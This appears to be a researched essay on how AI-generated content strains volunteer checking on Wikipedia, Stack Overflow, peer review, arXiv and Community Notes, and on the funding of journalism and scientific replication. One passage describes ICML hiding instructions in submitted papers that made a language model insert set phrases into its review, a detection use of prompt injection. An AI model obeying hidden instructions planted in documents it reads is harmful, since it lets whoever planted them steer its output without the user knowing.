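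Under a Wikipedia guideline of November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), people were not to generate new articles from scratch with language models. On March 20, 2026, editors extended this rule to existing articles after a discussion among more than 40 of them. People may still use AI to suggest refinements to their own writing, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

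The most useful change may be shifting the checking from patrollers to whoever wants to restore removed text. Under Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, that person must first review the text, which may mean checking that the sources support it. Patrollers no longer have to disprove every sentence, but an honest writer whose style resembles a chatbot's may have to do extra work.

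Wikipedia is also losing readers, some of whom might have become editors. Human traffic fell 8% over a year while automated crawlers increased total visits, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Liang Lyu and colleagues found in 2025 that, among new and popular articles, those covering material ChatGPT could already provide lost more views and edits than others. If contributors respond to the size of their audience, as they did in 2005, losing readers could reduce checking even where AI adds no bad text.

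### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has the opposite problem of too few submissions. Users vote on one another's answers and point out mistakes, and the results stay online for others to use. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared the site with Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to these sites. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the quality of posts, measured by votes, did not change significantly. AI was therefore replacing more than beginners' repetitive questions.

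The later fall was much larger. PPC Land counts 1,336,266 new questions in 2022 and 108,981 in 2025. The monthly count fell from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026. These counts leave out deleted questions, so the true fall was probably even steeper.

Stack Overflow's decline began before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates a faster fall to June 2020, more than two years before the chatbot's release. Many newcomers found the site unwelcoming, and Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* cites a 2023 moderators' strike as another disruption. The moderators were striking partly over a company policy that restricted them from removing suspected AI answers.

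Still, the earlier trend explains less than half of the fall after 2022. Questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. At that rate the site would have received about 817,000 in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. AI is the most plausible cause of most of the difference, though people also have less reason to ask questions on a site that others are leaving.

Individual programmers may be better off, since they get faster answers and can often test them by running the code. But nobody else sees or corrects an answer in a private chat. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs replace coders?* notes that routine questions generate the site's traffic, so losing them could also leave fewer people to answer the difficult ones.

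### Peer review and arXiv

Journals had trouble finding referees before language models existed. Publons, a service that tracks reviewing, reported that editors sent 1.9 invitations for each completed review in 2013 and 2.4 in 2017. Submissions to machine learning conferences then grew quickly. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received more than 21,000 in 2025, over twice as many as in 2020.

Many conferences now require authors to review other people's papers. This follows Ostrom's second principle, but people who have to review have a reason to let a chatbot do it. Pangram Labs, which sells an AI detector, classified 21% of about 76,000 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as fully AI-generated. GPTZero, another detection company, found at least 100 invented citations in about 50 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, roughly 1% of the papers it scanned. Both companies benefit from alarming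 results, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists.

ICML, another large conference, rejected 497 papers in 2026 because an author of each had used AI to review other papers after agreeing not to. The organisers detected this by hiding instructions in the papers that made a language model insert particular phrases into its review. This method caught reviewers who gave a chatbot the whole file and pasted in the answer, but it would miss anyone who rewrote the text.

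The preprint server arXiv publishes papers before peer review, after volunteer moderators have screened them. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which produced almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that detection tools are useful only for a short time because AI changes and users adapt. A one-year ban for a first offence also departs from Ostrom's advice to start with small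 penalties.

On October 1 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. A rejected paper still counts toward the limit, as the Chinese journalist 闻乐 (2026) reported, so people have a reason to send only their best work. But the limit applies only to the person who submits the paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by taking turns, and a group of five could in principle submit ten papers a month. In October arXiv received 42,000 new papers, more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the limit.

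### Who examined OpenAI's mathematics

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where no quota applied. Two weeks earlier, the company had announced an independent advisory group to guide the review of such results (*Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). But much of the public checking was done by mathematicians who chose papers close to their own work and by Lean users who compared the formal statements with the claims.

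OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10 another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call normal for frontier mathematics. Those 17 are about 2% of the manuscripts, but the figure depends on which ones people had read by then. Somebody quickly reran the machine check of a famous result about the Riemann zeta function, but an obscure result might wait years for a reader.

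Independent mathematicians had checked OpenAI's May proof about distances between points, but a later set of results, which noze describes as "agent-reviewed", had not yet been peer-reviewed. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes a public site where mathematicians would examine and correct AI-generated results together. The site could prevent several mathematicians from separately finding the same gap in a proof, but it would not by itself give them more time for checking.

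AI has also saved mathematicians work. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five papers, including one of his own, and the mistakes were all real. He had to examine only those five warnings, but he could not tell how many mistakes the AI had missed.

Authors can also run such checks before anyone else sees the paper. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to theorems on arXiv. The model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers posted up to July 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September. The rate probably fell because authors had begun checking their drafts with AI. However, the 1.5% represents just two papers, and authors who use a similar model will mostly remove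 the errors that GPT-6.1 Sol can detect.

### Community Notes

On X, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A simple majority would let the larger political side decide which notes appear. X instead fits a model in which the predicted rating that user u gives note n is

μ + aᵤ + bₙ + fᵤ × gₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, aᵤ is how generously the user rates notes, fᵤ is the user's viewpoint and gₙ is how much the note appeals to that viewpoint. bₙ measures how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. X normally publishes a note if it has enough ratings and bₙ reaches about 0.4.

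Suppose 80 raters lean one way (f = 1) and 20 the other (f = −1), all are equally generous, and μ is 0.2. The first note pleases all 80 and none of the 20. The second pleases 70% of each side. The first has more support overall, 80% to 70%, but its bₙ is only 0.3, while the second note's is 0.5. Only the second appears. (The real algorithm also shrinks extreme values.)

This protects against partisan voting but needs many ratings. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of the 1.7 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 never reached the public. The average wait for published notes fell from over 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. That is still slow, because most posts on a social network get most of their attention within a day or so.

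In 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes, with people still doing the rating. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker tested an AI writer on the live site for three months. Raters with different political views judged its notes more helpful than human notes on the same posts. A helpful rating doesn't establish that a note is accurate, but AI can clearly take over much of the research and writing.

Volunteers still have to rate the notes that AI writes. Li and Bakker's comparison covered 2,946 notes and drew on 108,169 ratings, about 37 per note. The institute found that one apparently automated account had submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, of which only 3.1% appeared. More AI writers will help most if they replace weak notes with good ones, and less if they only add to the notes awaiting ratings.

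### Comparing the responses

Each way of protecting volunteers' time shifts some of the cost to somebody else.

| Response | What it saves | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Entry barriers | Time spent on unknown senders | Newcomers without contacts |
| Quotas | Time spent on any one sender | Honest people who produce a lot |
| Disclosure rules | Little, unless checkers use the information | Authors who admit to using AI |
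| Automated triage | Time spent on obvious cases | People whose work looks suspicious |
| Pay | No time, but it attracts more checkers | Whoever funds it |

Entry barriers take little work to run. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, first-time contributors to arXiv need an endorsement from an established author. This requirement keeps out many careless submissions, but also some good ones from people outside universities.

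AI disclosure rules depend on authors being honest. Blake (2026), in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act*, cites an analysis of 75,172 papers published since 2023, of which about 0.1% disclosed AI use. Disclosure habits can change, though, and *Proofs and Prompts* reports that over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use in August and September 2026. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals should require detailed statements. These would help referees decide what to check, but authors who expect extra suspicion have a reason not to disclose.

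Automated triage has probably saved volunteers the most work, but it can drive away future volunteers. Aaron Halfaker and colleagues reported in 2013 that Wikipedia's anti-vandalism tools had also made it easier to reject newcomers' well-meant edits, and that fewer newcomers stayed as a result. A tool that sorts edits for people to examine carries less of this risk than one that deletes them.

Paying reviewers helps a little. When the journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered some referees $250, the share of invitations that led to a review rose from 42% to 50%, with no measurable change in quality. Submission fees can raise this money from the authors whose papers need review. The 2026 IJCAI conference on AI exempted papers whose authors had submitted nothing else, charged $100 for each of the others, and promised to spend the proceeds on reviewing.

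## Investigative journalism and the loss of its funding

A $250 fee buys a few hours of a referee's time. Newspapers once employed thousands of people to check claims full-time, mostly with money from advertisers who had no interest in the results.

### How advertising paid for investigations

American newspapers used to get about 80% of their revenue from advertising and 20% from subscriptions, the Stanford economist James Hamilton told ProMarket. Classified advertisements, such as those for jobs and flats, brought in 40% of the advertising money, or about a third of total revenue. By the late twentieth century most cities had only one large daily paper, so landlords and employers had few other ways to reach the whole city. Profit margins reached 30%, according to Reason's *Where Did All the Investigative Journalism Go?*, and publishers spent part of the money on reporting that few readers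 would have bought separately.

The same business model made papers less partisan. Hamilton traces this to the 1870s and 1880s, when publishers bought fast, expensive presses and needed more readers to cover the cost. A paper that dropped its party label could sell to supporters of both parties.

The publisher of an investigation captures little of its value. Many of the stories in Hamilton's book *Democracy's Detectives* (2016) cost $200,000 or $300,000 to report, according to Columbia Journalism Review. American copyright doesn't cover facts, so rivals can repeat a finding within minutes. Unlike short sellers, newspapers also don't bet against the companies they expose.

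In Nieman Reports, Hamilton describes a 1998 series in which the Washington Post found that police in Washington, D.C. shot and killed more people per resident than police in other large American cities. At least nine people spent about eight months on the series, assembling data from court records and legal settlements because nobody kept an accurate count. Hamilton puts the cost at $487,000 in 2013 dollars. The police chief then tightened the rules on shooting at people in cars and added 100,000 hours of training. Fatal shootings fell from 12 in 1998 to four in 1999 and one in 2000.

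American regulators value a reduction in risk that saves one life on average at $9.2 million. The extra training cost about $4.2 million, so in the first year society gained

(8 × $9.2 million − $4.2 million) / $487,000 ≈ $142

for each dollar the Post spent.

This estimate credits the series with the whole fall, some of which might have happened anyway. But preventing about half a death would have been enough to justify the cost of the series and the training. A more serious problem is that most investigations change much less than this one, which won a Pulitzer Prize. If one in 20 did as much good and the rest did none, the average return would still be about $7 per dollar. Almost none of that would go to the newspaper, because the people whom the police didn't shoot can't know that the Post's reporting protected them.

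### How the money disappeared

Craigslist, a website that runs most classified advertisements for free, began spreading from San Francisco to other cities in 2000. Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated that the site had saved advertisers about $5 billion by 2007. Other advertisers moved to Google and Facebook. The Pew Research Center estimated that American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2022. Milena Djourelova and colleagues found that papers that relied more on classifieds cut more newsroom staff and political coverage after Craigslist arrived.

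Search engines competed with news sites for advertising but also sent them readers. An AI answer can make the visit unnecessary. When Pew tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025, they clicked on a search result 8% of the time if Google showed an AI summary and 15% if it didn't. Some of that difference may be due to the kinds of question that trigger a summary.

Traffic has since fallen at almost all local papers as Google sends them fewer readers (Culpepper, 2026, *Traffic is declining for local newspapers*). PennLive, the site of a Pennsylvania paper, had about 12.5 million visits in August 2025 and 8.2 million a year later. Over four years, newspapers' digital traffic fell by half (久遠, 2026, *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合*). None of these figures separates the effect of AI from other causes, such as readers' move to video and social media.

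Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 American newspapers closed, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). That left 238 counties without any local source of news, 26 more than a year earlier. About 5,400 papers remain, 40% fewer than in 2004. Newspapers were under pressure from AI and also from the price of newsprint, which rose nearly 18% in a year.

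Most of the papers that closed were small, and few of them could have afforded an eight-month investigation. Job cuts at surviving papers may matter more for investigative reporting. Newspaper employment has fallen by more than three-quarters since 2005, according to PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025). Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* puts the number of local journalists at the equivalent of 7.8 per 100,000 residents, down from about 40 in 2002. The group campaigns for public support for journalism, but the decline is not in doubt. In November 2026, executives at the newspaper chain McClatchy told staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business model, according to Keierleber's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (2026).

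### What happens after a paper closes

Lenders seem to charge local governments more after a newspaper closes. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2018), in *Financing Dies in Darkness?*, found that interest rates on new American local government bonds rose by 5.5 basis points, or 0.055 percentage points, in the three years after a closure. The rise was 10.6 basis points for bonds that governments repay from a particular project's income, which officials can more easily misuse. The paper's abstract puts the cost of a closure at about $650,000 for an average bond issue of $65 million over ten years, but this figure is based on a rise of 10 basis points. The average rise of 5.5 basis points would cost about $360,000.

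A town in decline might lose its newspaper and its lenders' confidence at the same time, so Gao and colleagues tested whether the closure itself raised rates:

- They compared each county with a neighbour of similar population that still had its own paper. Rates in the county that lost a paper rose by 7.3 basis points more.
- They separated counties with few newspapers from counties with many. A closure raised rates by 10.3 points where papers were scarce and had no significant effect elsewhere.
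- They used the arrival of Craigslist, which raised the chance of a closure by about 10 percentage points for reasons unrelated to local government. Closures linked to Craigslist raised rates by four to six points.

Craigslist also took revenue from papers that stayed open, so some of the effect measured in the Craigslist test may come from reporters losing their jobs at those papers rather than from closures. Those job losses would still reduce scrutiny. Together, the three tests make it unlikely that economic decline explains the whole result. Local government payrolls also grew after closures, by about $1.4 million in the median county.

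Companies also seem to behave worse after a local paper closes. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2021) followed 10,647 facilities owned by listed companies between 2000 and 2017. In the three years after a closure, recorded violations of federal rules rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. Local papers depend on large employers for advertising and readers, which could have made them too reluctant to criticize those employers for a closure to matter. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that papers near a DuPont plant played down its pollution with a toxic chemical. The data include only violations that federal agencies caught, so if reporters used to alert the agencies, a closure would also hide some violations and the true rise would be larger.

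Research on politics mostly compares places with more and less coverage. James Snyder and David Strömberg found that newspapers cover members of Congress more when their markets match the members' districts. Members from such districts vote against their party more often and bring more federal money home. Filipe Campante and Quoc-Anh Do found more corruption in states whose capitals are far from the main centres of population. Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues studied American papers that opened or closed between 1869 and 1928, and estimated that one more newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points. Voters had no radio or television news for most of that period, so a closure today could have a different effect.

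### A model of news, platforms and AI

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model what happens when readers get news without visiting whoever produced it. If all news is true, the amount of new information is

I = ((1 − λ) × v / c)^(1/(ε − σ)).

Here λ is the share of reading time that goes to platforms and AI systems instead of news sites, v is the value of new information to readers, and c is the cost of producing it. The exponents ε and σ describe how costs and readers' interest change as output grows. Old information becomes less relevant at a constant rate, so society's stock of information settles at the level where new reporting just replaces the loss.

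The ratio v/c depends on that stock. It is low when people know very little, because reporters need existing knowledge to work from, and low again when little remains to discover. The model can therefore collapse. With the numbers that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use to draw their graphs, the results are:

| Reading time lost to platforms and AI | Stock of information in the long run | Starting stock needed to avoid collapse |
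|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 51% | 0 | No stock is enough |

These numbers do not come from data, so the 51% is not a forecast. But as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of expertise, the stock can shrink gradually and then vanish after one more small change.

AI also helps people find and use existing information, which partly offsets the damage. With the same numbers, if 20% of reading time were lost and this efficiency improved by 40%, the stock of information would shrink by 16%, but readers could use 18% more information. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say the effect of greater efficiency could be positive or negative, whereas lost visits always do harm.

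They then allow producers to publish lies. Let ω be the share of readers who can recognise a lie and θ the cost of producing a lie relative to the truth. If readers value new information equally, the share of new content that is false is

P = 1 − (ω/(1 − ω) × θ/(1 − θ))^(1/(1 − σ)),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose 60% of readers can recognise lies and σ is 0.5. Nobody publishes lies as long as they cost at least 40% as much as the truth. At 30%, lies make up 59% of new content, and at 20% they make up 86%. AI probably lowers θ. Its effect on ω is less clear because it can help both liars and readers.

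Nothing in the model makes up for the lost revenue, and correcting falsehoods is itself a public good. Open Forum's *How AI rots our information* (2026) concludes that the market "will not self-correct". Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are more cautious, writing that quality may decline without regulation. They call for content moderation, accountability for falsehoods and stronger intellectual property protection for news, but don't work out the details. They add that a monopoly AI company might leave news producers enough revenue to survive, since it would need their reporting later, while competing companies might not.

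The model omits subscriptions and reputation, which could slow the decline. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a field experiment in which concern about AI-made misinformation increased demand for the most trusted news sources. Intermediaries can also send readers to news sites. Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil found that visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8% to 14% after Google News shut down in Spain in 2014. But Google News users had to click on a headline to read the story, whereas an AI answer often gives people less reason to click.

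### Professional fact-checkers

Fact-checking organisations do the narrower job of testing public statements already made. FactCheck.org began in 2003 and PolitiFact in 2007. Their work corrects beliefs. In 2020, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and readers' accuracy rose by 0.59 points on a five-point scale.

Fact-checkers may also deter false statements. Before the 2012 election, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to some state legislators, warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Fact-checkers and reporters later questioned the accuracy of those legislators less often than that of other legislators. But such criticism was rare in every group, so the result depends on a small number of cases.

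From 2016 Meta, the owner of Facebook, paid outside organisations to check posts, and became one of the largest funders of fact-checking. The fact-checkers chose their own verdicts, but Meta exempted politicians' posts and could cancel the contracts at any time. In 2025 it ended the programme in the United States and switched to a system modelled on Community Notes. Google stopped funding Full Fact, a British fact-checker, the same year.

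### What could replace the advertising money

Replacing lost reporting would cost far less than replacing lost advertising revenue, most of which never paid for journalists. Pew counted about 71,000 newsroom jobs at American newspapers in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020. Restoring the 40,000 lost jobs would cost $3.2 billion a year, assuming $80,000 per job.

Philanthropy has raised a small part of this. In 2023, Press Forward, a group of foundations, pledged $500 million over five years, which averages about 3% of the $3.2 billion each year. According to *Digital startups are a bright spot* (Kennedy, 2025), about 90% of the largest national grants went to metropolitan areas, while the places without local news are mostly rural. Donors can also steer reporting towards subjects they care about, though an outlet with many donors depends less on any one of them.

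Public broadcasters are now competing for the same donations. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had promised them over two years. A public broadcaster can be very independent when its funding is secure, but the politicians these broadcasters reported on could take their funding away.

Subscriptions protect papers from governments and advertisers. The Baltimore Banner, which started in 2022 with a pledge of $50 million from a hotel executive, has 100 journalists and 82,000 paying subscribers, according to Rebuild Local News. Few towns have enough subscribers to support a paper this way, since fewer than one in five Americans pay for news. A paywall also makes a finding a club good, available only to subscribers, unless the paper makes important stories free.

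AI companies have begun to pay for news, mainly from large publishers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years, an average of about 0.5% of News Corp's revenue each year. A small weekly has little bargaining power. Newspapers that came to rely on such payments would also have a reason to cover AI companies less critically.

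Tax credits can support reporters without letting officials choose which ones. New York set aside $30 million a year from 2025 for credits that cover half of the first $50,000 of a local journalist's salary. Government advertising is riskier if officials decide where it goes. Rafael Di Tella and Ignacio Franceschelli found that, between 1998 and 2007, four Argentine newspapers gave government corruption less space on their front pages in months when they received more government advertising. Maryland's legislature has reserved a share of state advertising for local newsrooms. If a formula divides that money, officials have less room to punish critics.

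### How AI cuts the cost of an investigation

AI can reduce the cost of investigations. The last chapter of Hamilton's 2016 book covers computational tools for investigative reporting, and reporters have since used AI on document collections too large to read. For *Missing in Chicago*, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024, the Invisible Institute trained a machine-learning tool on police misconduct files that volunteers had labelled. The tool found 54 complaints about missing-person cases among thousands of files. The New York Times used AI in 2024 to transcribe and search hundreds of hours of leaked recordings from a network of election activists. In both cases, reporters could check what the software found against the original files and recordings, but they could not check what it had missed.

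Savings like these apply to only part of the work. Suppose that half of the Post's $487,000 was spent on assembling data and that AI had cut that cost by 80%. The Post would still have spent about $290,000, mostly on persuading people to talk, confirming their accounts and getting legal advice.

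## Replication programmes in science

A scientist who checks a published finding can follow the original method, whereas a reporter often has to work out how to investigate something nobody has examined before. Repeating a biomedical study costs about a quarter as much as a new one, according to the think tank IFP's *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025). Yet replications, which repeat earlier studies to see whether the results hold, make up only 0.1% to 0.5% of published papers in economics, psychology and the health sciences.

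### Why researchers rarely repeat each other's work

Journals prefer new results, and universities hire and promote people who publish them. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) notes that replications can be slow, hard to publish and professionally risky. Replicators earn little credit for confirming a finding, and if they fail to confirm it, they may antagonise someone who later referees their papers. The same risk deterred reviewers from joining the ERROR project. Most of the benefit of replication goes to later readers, who avoid building on a false result.

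Many failed replications remain private. IFP describes students who can't reproduce a famous result, assume they have made a mistake and move on without telling anyone. Students in other laboratories then waste months on the same attempt.

A class assignment led to one of the best-known corrections in economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that, since the Second World War, advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper to argue for spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, picked it for a course that required him to replicate a published study. He couldn't get the same result from public data, so he asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet, and found that a formula averaged 15 countries instead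 of 20. In April 2013 he and two professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, reported that the high-debt economies had grown by an average of 2.2% a year.

The spreadsheet error explained only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the two figures. Most of the rest came from missing years and from the way Reinhart and Rogoff weighted countries, which counted one very bad year in New Zealand as much as 19 years in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but defended their weighting, and pointed out that heavily indebted countries still grew more slowly than others.

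### Three ways to repeat a study

Researchers use "replication" for three kinds of check, which differ greatly in cost.

| Check | What it can reveal | Typical cost without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original code on the original data | Missing files and numbers that don't match the paper | Hundreds of dollars |
| Reanalyse the same data with other reasonable methods | Results that depend on one debatable choice | About 13 working days |
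| Repeat the study with new data | Flukes and results peculiar to the original sample | About $75,000 in laboratory biology |

The cost of a rerun comes from *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026). The 13 days are an average for teams that usually did both a rerun and a reanalysis, and would cost about $5,000 at $400 a day. IFP bases its $75,000 figure on a cancer biology project that spent $52,574 per paper, not counting donated supplies and some administration.

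Herndon found the spreadsheet error in Reinhart and Rogoff's "Growth in a Time of Debt" by reading the formula. A rerun alone would not have exposed it, because the spreadsheet gave the same growth figure of −0.1% every time. Addressing the dispute over weighting required a reanalysis, and even that couldn't show whether debt slows growth or slow growth leads to debt.

### What the large projects found

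Four large projects have measured how often published results hold. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as strong.

| Project | What it checked | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies, with new data | Significant result in the same direction | 36% |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 50 experiments from 23 papers, with new data | Effect met at least three of five criteria | 46% of effects |
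| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, with independent data | Significant result in the same direction | 49% |
| Institute for Replication, 2026 | 110 papers in economics and political science, mostly with the same data | Rerun matched the paper | 85% |
| | | Significant result survived reanalysis | 72% |

The Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit, coordinated the psychology project, with money from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation and much unpaid work by 270 researchers. The replications found effects that were, on average, half as large as in the original studies. Critics objected that some replications had departed too far from the original methods. A later project, Many Labs 5, repeated ten of the disputed studies with methods revised after expert review. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was still only 0.05, compared with 0.37 in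 the originals.

The same foundation paid for the cancer project, which took eight years. Its organisers chose 53 influential papers and planned to repeat 193 experiments, but completed only 50. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough to repeat without asking the original authors for details. For about a third of the experiments, the authors were unhelpful or did not reply. The 46% therefore does not cover the 143 experiments the project never completed, and many of those claims may be just as hard for others to check.

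DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded the SCORE programme to find out whether people or algorithms could predict which research claims are reliable. Its first award to the Center for Open Science, in 2019, was more than $7.6 million. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports on replications of claims from papers published from 2009 to 2018. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small replication samples are unlikely to explain most failures to replicate, because the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

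SCORE's replication success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success. The highest figure comes from pooling the old and new data, which favours the original finding. Tyner and colleagues warn that a failed replication doesn't prove the original claim wrong, since a difference in setting may have changed the result. In a separate part of SCORE, researchers checked claims by repeating the same analysis on the same data. They reproduced about half of these claims precisely and three-quarters at least approximately, according to the Center for Open Science.

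The Institute for Replication, founded by the economist Abel Brodeur and supported by Open Philanthropy, runs one-day "replication games" at which small teams check recent papers. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) say their figures may be an upper bound, because every journal in the sample requires authors to share data and code. More experienced teams found more fragile results. When teams changed how a study measured its outcome, only 45% of significant results remained significant.

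### Which studies to repeat

Replication projects have chosen studies in different ways. SCORE drew 1,500 eligible papers at random, but replicated mainly those for which it could find a willing team and affordable methods. Teams at the replication games usually pick from about five papers, and only 3.6% said they had chosen one because they doubted its main result.

Random selection is useful for estimating how much of a field is reliable. A funder that wants to prevent harm should instead repeat a study when

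p × s × H > C,

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, H is the harm from relying on it, s is the share of that harm that a failed replication would prevent and C is the cost of the replication. The share s matters because people go on using discredited findings. IFP estimates that a failed replication cuts a paper's citations by about 10% in the first year and 35% after a few years.

IFP applies this rule to biomedical papers, counting only wasted research as harm. It assumes that a new paper costs $300,000 and that the replication comes three years after publication. Its estimates imply these savings for a $75,000 replication:

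| Citations expected over 15 years | Chance that the paper is wrong | Average saving | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | $12,000 | $0.16 |
| 200 | 20% | $102,000 | $1.36 |
| 600 | 33% | $583,000 | $7.77 |

Replicating a paper is a better use of money than new research if it saves more than a dollar per dollar spent, but most papers don't meet that threshold. Waiting until six years after publication to replicate a paper with 200 citations would cut the return from $1.36 to $0.71 per dollar spent.

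These estimates may be too low. The 11% comes from the Institute for Replication's reports on economics and political science, which mostly used the original data and so could miss findings that would fail with new data. The calculation also leaves out harm to patients, which can be much greater than the harm from wasted research. IFP mentions the fraudulent DECREASE trials, which made a harmful treatment before surgery look beneficial and may have led to tens of thousands of deaths.

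Even on these estimates, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) could usefully spend about $675 million a year, or 1.4% of its budget, replicating some 9,000 papers. That is far more than the roughly $20 million that IFP thinks went to biomedical replications over a decade, but far less than the 20% of the budget that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. suggested before he became health secretary.

### Public funding and changes of government

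The main Dutch research funder, NWO, started a €3 million replication programme in 2016, as Editage Insights' *Dutch organization launches world’s first national fund for replication studies* reported at the time. The government later promised €20 million a year from 2022 to 2031 for open science as a whole, according to Open Science NL's *Work Programme 2024-2025* (2024). A coalition that planned deep cuts to universities took office in 2024, but Open Science NL still included replication studies in the programme it approved in November 2025. The next month, four researchers at one university alone won replication grants, according to VU Amsterdam's *Open Science NL grants for open science infrastructure and replication studies* (2025).

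The US Congress required the NIH to fund replications in its 2024 budget. The scheme offered up to $50,000 per study, but Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* pointed out that applicants had to supply methods and materials that only the original researchers would have. Those researchers have little reason to volunteer their most doubtful work.

Replication became a higher priority after the change of president in 2025. The NIH held a prize competition for ideas about what to replicate, and in April 2026 it announced a wider initiative to make replication routine (NIH 2026). It has also proposed a programme, R3PEATS, which would cost $175 million over five years from 2027, including $20 million a year for replication centres (NIH budget figures). At $75,000 per study, the centres could repeat about 270 studies a year, or 3% of the 9,000 that IFP considers worth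 repeating.

Political support can provide money but also threaten independence. Many scientists feared that President Trump's 2025 order on "gold standard science" would let political appointees dismiss findings they disliked. Under the NIH plan, outside researchers would suggest studies for the centres to replicate, and a committee of outside experts would review the proposals. But the committee would only advise, and the NIH would approve its members.

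Britain's Conservative government created a Metascience Unit to fund research on how science works, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, though the unit isn't a standing replication service. Public support has survived changes of government in all three countries, but often as short grant rounds, which don't allow a laboratory to hire permanent staff. Even the ten-year Dutch commitment doesn't reserve a fixed amount for replication.

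### AI agents that rerun published analyses

AI agents have quickly become good at rerunning code. In a randomised trial in 2024, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the selected results, teams with ChatGPT as an assistant 91%, and teams that let ChatGPT lead 37%. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two agents that could run and repair code themselves. The better one, Claude Code, reproduced every selected result for 78% of 54 papers.

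Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, used an AI workflow to try to reproduce results from 384 papers in three leading political science journals. It fully reproduced the main regression tables of 237 of the 251 papers with usable data and code, or 94%. The median paper took under ten minutes. Most of the other 133 papers had no published files, and the rest relied on restricted data. The share of all papers that could be reproduced rose from 30% to 80% after the journals adopted rules on sharing data, so these rules made more papers reproducible than a better AI could have without the files.

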